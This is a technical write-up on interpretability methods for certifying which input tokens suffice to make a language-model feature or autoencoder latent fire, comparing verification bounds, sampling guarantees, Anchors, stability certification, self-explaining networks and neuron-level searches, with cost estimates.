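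The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. If the table's structure is simple enough, a small automaton reproduces it exactly. Otherwise, the automaton approximates it.

The table is too large for this to work with real vocabularies. Beginnings of up to two tokens would already require about 66 billion rows with Gemma-2-2B's 255,994 ordinary tokens. The theory also covers only a single attention layer without an MLP or normalisation, and Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested it on a real transformer.

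### What a proof for one latent would need

To prove that a context is strictly sufficient for an autoencoder latent, a verifier would have to bound how much replacing the other tokens can change each computation leading to the latent. The encoder is the easiest part to bound. Before the encoder sets weak values to zero, a latent's value is $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the model's activation vector at the pivot. If each entry of $x$ can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the value can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights in $w$. A TopK autoencoder is harder to verify, because the proof also has to show that the latent remains among the $k$ largest.

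Normalisation can make bounds much looser. Suppose a number ranges from 2 to 4, its divisor ranges from 1 to 2, and the number is always twice the divisor. The result is always 2, but a verifier that treats the two as independent can only bound it between 1 and 4.

Token changes are also much larger than those in the image experiments. A small ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word, while a region large enough to hold several words, like the boxes of La Malfa and colleagues, also contains mixtures of their embeddings. A verifier can exclude the mixtures by branching on which word occupies a position, but the number of cases multiplies with each additional position.

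Restricting the problem to the first layer makes an exact check possible for some latents. Take a ReLU autoencoder trained on the output of a single attention head. The pivot's query is known, and each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Let $s_i$ be the attention score of token $i$ and $v_i$ the information the head brings from it. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{s_i}$ and add up to 1, so for a positive threshold the latent fires exactly when

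$$\sum_i e^{s_i}\,(w \cdot v_i + b - \tau) \ge 0,$$

where the sum includes the pivot. Each token contributes a separate term. To find the worst replacement text, one can therefore choose the word with the lowest term at each free position independently. For 100 free positions and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this means computing about five million terms, with no need to try combinations of words.

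This also gives a smallest strictly sufficient context, by the same argument as for perceptrons. One subtracts the lowest possible term at each position from the actual term, then keeps the positions with the largest differences until the worst-case sum is no longer negative. The result depends on the length of the original context. If the pivot and the kept tokens together contribute 6, and the worst word at every other position contributes −0.5, the kept tokens are sufficient with 12 free positions but not with 13.

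If a latent depends on several heads, adding up each head's worst case gives only a bound, because the worst-case text may differ between heads. In later layers, a token's key and value also depend on the tokens before it, so the terms are no longer separate.

For latents in later layers, one can run the model on every allowed text if there are few enough. This avoids loose bounds and tests the model exactly as it runs.

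| Free positions | Words allowed at each | Texts to run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 20 | about 10 trillion |
| 1 | 255,994 | 255,994 |
| 2 | 255,994 | about 66 billion |

With 64 tokens per text, 3.2 million runs would process about 205 million tokens, less than a tenth of what the larger CircuitLens test searched. But every position that isn't free counts as part of the explanation, so if this check proved that five tokens in a 64-token context don't matter, the explanation would still be 59 tokens long. In a seven-token context, it could prove that two tokens are sufficient, as long as the replacements come from the 20-word lists.

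## Estimating sufficiency by sampling

Running the model on every allowed text is rarely possible, but a random sample is enough for a weaker guarantee. Each sample keeps the tokens in $S$ and replaces the others with draws from a stated distribution $D$. The fraction of samples in which the feature still fires estimates the probability that defines δ-sufficiency. This method works for any model we can run and doesn't require analysing the weights.

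### How many runs it takes

Let $q$ be the true probability of firing with $S$ kept, and let $\hat q$ be the share of $N$ independent runs in which the feature fires. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat q - q| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance at or below $\alpha$, one sets the right-hand side to at most $\alpha$ and solves for $N$:

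$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of 0.05 with 99% confidence means $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which gives 1,060 runs. For the "bark" feature with only "dog" kept, the true probability was 3/4, so the estimate would fall between 0.70 and 0.80 at least 99% of the time. That is enough to accept {dog} for δ = 0.6 or reject it for δ = 0.9, but not to decide whether it is sufficient for δ = 0.75.

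Fewer runs are enough if the feature never fails. If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the chance of $N$ passes in a row is at most $0.95^N$, which drops below 1% at $N = 90$. So 90 straight passes show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. But this test rejects many good sets. A set that fails only 1% of the time passes all 90 runs only about 40% of the time.

Testing many candidates and picking the best one tends to select sets whose estimates are too high by chance. One remedy is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of candidates, so that all the estimates are accurate at once with 99% confidence. With 1,000 candidates chosen before sampling starts, the number of runs needed for each candidate rises from 1,060 to 2,442.

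None of these numbers depends on model size or context length, although each run takes longer with a larger model or a longer text. Context length does affect the number of runs needed if a search can return any subset. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) proves a bound that holds simultaneously for all $2^b$ subsets of a text with $b$ words. For 100 words and the same error and confidence, it requires 14,923 runs per subset, and each extra word adds about 139 runs.

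### Anchors

Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) uses this kind of estimate in a search that starts with an empty set of words and adds one word at a time. At each step, it looks for the extended sets with the highest precision, which is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other words are replaced.

The search maintains a confidence interval for each set's precision and takes new samples only where they could change the choice, because testing every set equally would waste runs on poor ones. To find a single best set, it samples the current best set and the other set with the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the current best set's lower limit. The full version keeps the ten best sets at each step, so it can recover from a bad choice. Before accepting a set, it continues sampling until the lower limit on precision is above 95%.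 Among accepted sets, it chooses the one that applies to the most sampled texts. Explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

The guarantee for choosing sets covers each step separately, so the chance of at least one poor choice grows with the number of steps. The final set is also not guaranteed to be short. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that the search can always reach the required precision by keeping the whole input. Later work such as *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing stored rules.

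The released software also samples differently from the method in the original paper. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech, but Lopardo and colleagues found that, by default, the software replaces each free word with the placeholder "UNK" with probability 1/2.

Sampling can leave a necessary word out of an explanation. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears five times, the chance that all five copies are replaced by "UNK" is 1/32, or about 3%. Keeping only "good" fixed then preserves the prediction 97% of the time, so the anchor leaves out "very". With four copies, the figure is 94%, just under the threshold, so the anchor includes "very". Lopardo and colleagues saw this switch in the real software. The estimate is accurate in both cases, but a reader could easily conclude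 from the first anchor that "very" doesn't matter.

### Restoring omitted words

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) mask everything in the input outside the explanation, restore a few of the masked parts, and check whether the prediction changes. This avoids inventing replacement text. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts "loggerhead turtle" from a selection of image regions, but restoring three more regions changes the prediction to "coral reef".

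For a feature, let $F(T)$ be 1 if it fires when the model sees only the tokens in $T$, and 0 otherwise. The stability rate of an explanation $S$ at radius $r$ is

$$\rho_r(S) = \Pr_T\big[F(T) = F(S)\big],$$

where $T$ is a random set that contains $S$ and at most $r$ other tokens from the text, with every such set equally likely. For the "bark" feature with $S$ = {dog} and $r = 1$, the possible sets are {dog}, {dog, tree} and {dog, loud}. The feature fires on two of them, so the rate is 2/3. With $r = 2$, the full set {dog, tree, loud} also counts, and the rate is 3/4.

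Their stability certification algorithm draws $N$ of these sets and reports the share that preserve the output. Its two theorems are the Hoeffding and zero-failure bounds given above. If $r$ covers all the omitted tokens, a rate of exactly 1 is the same as deletion sufficiency for an explanation on which the feature fires. A sample without failures shows only that the rate is probably close to 1.

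The definition compares the output after tokens are restored with the output on $S$, not on the full text. A sparse latent that is inactive on $S$, and stays inactive when a few more tokens are restored, would therefore get a perfect score, so one must first check that the feature fires on $S$. Most of the sets of restored tokens are also large. With 95 omitted tokens and $r = 10$, about 89% of the samples restore exactly ten tokens, so the result is little evidence about restoring one or two. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious version that measures each number of restored tokens separately and takes the lowest rate.

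They tested the method on image classifiers and on RoBERTa models that classified 10,653 tweets. Each explanation kept the top 25% of inputs as ranked by LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, another gradient method or at random. They allowed an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, which takes 150 runs. On images, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than the gradient methods, and all four were more stable than random selection. On tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart.

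MuS, the older method for certifying stability, averages a model's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. If each part of the input is kept with probability $\lambda$, MuS can certify stability for a radius of at most $1/(2\lambda)$ restored parts, which is two for $\lambda = 0.25$. The guarantee is absolute within that radius, but it applies to the averaged model, which is less accurate than the original. Sampling gave useful results at much larger radii without changing the model.

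### Networks that output their own explanations

A network can also learn to select the sufficient words itself. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) gives a classifier a second output that scores each input between 0 and 1. The inputs that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each example twice, first in full and then with the unselected inputs replaced. Training rewards correct predictions, agreement between the two passes, and short explanations.

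The table compares this approach with two search methods, Anchors and SIS, on film reviews (IMDB) and sentence relations (SNLI). Each cell gives the IMDB result first, then the SNLI result. The search methods were applied to ordinary BERT classifiers, while the trained networks produced explanations for their own predictions. The last two columns show the share of texts on which the selected words were sufficient.

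| Method | Seconds per text | Text kept | Mask tokens elsewhere | Random tokens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 22.4 / 94.8 | 1.1% / 10.0% | 39.6% / 40.2% | 89.1% / 35.2% |
| SIS | 14.9 / 23.1 | 22.6% / 12.7% | 97.9% / 49.3% | 89.0% / 44.8% |
| Trained with mask tokens | 0.001 / 0.001 | 29.0% / 39.0% | 98.1% / 95.9% | not given |
| Trained with random tokens | 0.001 / 0.001 | 49.7% / 53.7% | not given | 95.7% / 95.4% |

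The trained networks produce explanations thousands of times faster, and those explanations are more often sufficient. The networks' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Anchors also ran past a ten-minute limit on 20% of the film reviews. But the trained networks' explanations are long. With random-token training, they keep about half the text, which may mean that the network barely learned to select. In a separate test on digit images, explanations settled at half the input when the reward for brevity was close to zero, because the scores stayed near their random starting values. Comparing the selections with random halves of the same texts would show whether this happened here.

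Training takes about twice as much computation as usual. To avoid retraining the language model that contains a feature, one could train a separate network to propose tokens, then test its proposals by sampling.

### Conditions on neurons

The same idea can explain a model's output by its internal state. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of neurons in Gemma-2-2B that preserves the model's next token when the prompt changes. This reverses the task of explaining a feature, since the neurons are now the explanation.

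WASD first creates edited versions of the prompt and runs Circuit Tracer, a tool from Anthropic that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. It ranks the neurons by average contribution and goes down the list, fixing each one at a set value and keeping it only if the model then gives its original output on more of the edited prompts. Once the model does so on at least 90% of them, WASD tries to drop each of the kept neurons in turn.

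| Method | Output preserved, film reviews | Output preserved, factual statements | Neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer, top 3 | 46.4% | 48.0% | 3 |
| Circuit Tracer, top 10 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 10 |
| WASD | 91.9% | 92.6% | 1.5 / 2.8 |

High contribution scores alone were thus a poor guide to sufficiency, but they were useful for ordering a search. However, WASD fixes each neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, a factor the researchers chose by trying several values. At that strength, a neuron may force an output that it wouldn't normally determine. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that too large a factor would only reveal which output a single neuron promotes. In another experiment, fixing neurons found from Chinese prompts made the model complete English prompts in Chinese 89.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that these neurons can control the output language,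 but it doesn't establish that they explain the model's behaviour at ordinary activations.

The search took about 44 seconds per explanation on eight GPUs, in addition to 38 seconds for Circuit Tracer. Yu and colleagues don't guarantee that the search finds the smallest set.

### What a sample can miss

If one replacement text in a million stops the feature from firing, there is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,060 runs will include such a text. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that a sample that never contains the event can't be used to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

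Multilevel splitting can estimate the rate of rarer failures by writing a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose an activation is usually near 6.0 and the threshold is 3.0. One could find texts on which it falls below 5.0, vary those texts to find some below 4.0, and vary these again to get below 3.0. If one text in 100 passes each stage, the failure rate is one in a million.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this method to transformers with one, two and four layers to estimate how often a model would output a given token, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Their method varies the model's internal activations, assuming they follow a fitted distribution, so its estimates are biased where the fit is poor. It was more accurate than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models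 when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method was better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty because it tends to overestimate rare events, a bias that might reasonably be preferred for safety monitoring.

Even if replacements that stop the feature from activating are rare under $D$, an attacker who chooses the text needs only one. Jin and colleagues therefore describe their certificates as "statistical rather than robustly adversarial". One can search for harmful replacements with gradients, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur did when training some of their image classifiers, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

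A certificate also applies only to the distribution used for the test, as shown by the gap between random and mask tokens for Anchors on film reviews. Even within $D$, the average can hide a consistent failure. For example, a feature could fail on every legal contract and still pass at 95% if contracts make up less than 5% of the replacement texts.

Minimality is harder to establish than sufficiency because it requires showing that every proper subset fails. For a five-token explanation, testing the set and its 31 proper subsets with 1,753 runs each would take about 56,000 runs. This would settle the question only if no subset's firing probability was too close to δ. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues leave open how to preserve minimality guarantees when the probabilities are estimates.

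### Propose, prune, certify

Gradients, search and sampling can each do the part they are good at:

1. **Propose.** Rank the tokens by a gradient score and keep enough of them for the feature to fire on a small pool of replacement texts.
2. **Prune.** Try to drop each remaining token, starting with the lowest score, and check each deletion on the pool.
3. **Certify.** Fix the resulting set and test it on new replacement texts.

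The final set must be tested on new texts because it may have passed the earlier tests by luck. Suppose a search tries 1,000 sets that each keep the feature firing only 80% of the time, using 20 replacement texts per set. About 12 of them will pass all 20 tests, and the search may well return one of these. Since the final set no longer changes, certifying it takes 1,060 fresh runs however many sets the search tried. If the set fails and the search starts again, the next attempt needs another fresh sample and a stricter confidence level.

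Misleading gradients can't invalidate the certificate, and the words with the largest gradients are often roughly the right ones. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors with the words that had the largest gradients, weighted to favour rare words, in networks with 3 to 20 layers. The overlap, measured as shared words divided by all words in either set, averaged between 0.45 and 0.76 depending on the network and dataset. It was usually higher when the classifier was less confident. These networks used only word counts, so the result may not carry over to transformers, where word order matters.

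No published work appears to combine ranking by attribution, pruning and certification for language model features, though earlier methods use some of these steps. Jin and colleagues certified the stability of the top-scoring words but didn't prune them. WASD uses attribution to order a search and then prunes, but it works on neurons and doesn't give a confidence bound. The input reduction of Feng and colleagues prunes words but doesn't sample replacements.

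### What it would cost

Consider a feature with 20 passages of 64 tokens each. Gradient scores take one forward and one backward pass per passage, and a backward pass to the embeddings takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Suppose the gradients select 20 tokens and the search tests the removal of each on 20 replacement texts, which adds 400 runs. The final test adds another 90 or 1,060 runs. The times below assume a model of about two billion parameters on a GPU that processes 25,000 tokens per second. They exclude the time needed to generate replacement texts.

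| Procedure | Passes per passage | One feature | A million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores only | 2 | 0.1 seconds | 28 GPU-hours |
| With pruning and 90 final runs | 492 | 25 seconds | 7,000 GPU-hours |
| With pruning and 1,060 final runs | 1,462 | 75 seconds | 20,800 GPU-hours |

The full procedure takes about 730 times as much compute as the gradient scores. The difference hardly matters for one feature, but for a million features the gradient scores would take a day on one GPU and the full procedure more than two years. That is still in line with current practice. At its reported speed, CircuitLens would need 8,000 GPU-hours for a million latents, although it uses 100 passages for each. Features in early layers would take less compute, because each run can stop at the feature's layer.

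A million features with 20 passages each would also produce 20 million certificates. If each certificate has 99% confidence, up to 1% of the inadequate sets could pass. Being 99% confident that none of them passes would take 418 failure-free runs per set instead of 90.

Auditing a random sample of the gradient explanations would take much less compute than certifying them all. Testing 1,060 explanations on 1,060 replacement texts each would take about 1.1 million runs, or 48 minutes at the speed assumed above. This would estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of all the explanations that are sufficient, apart from uncertainty about those close to the required probability. It wouldn't identify which of the untested explanations fail.
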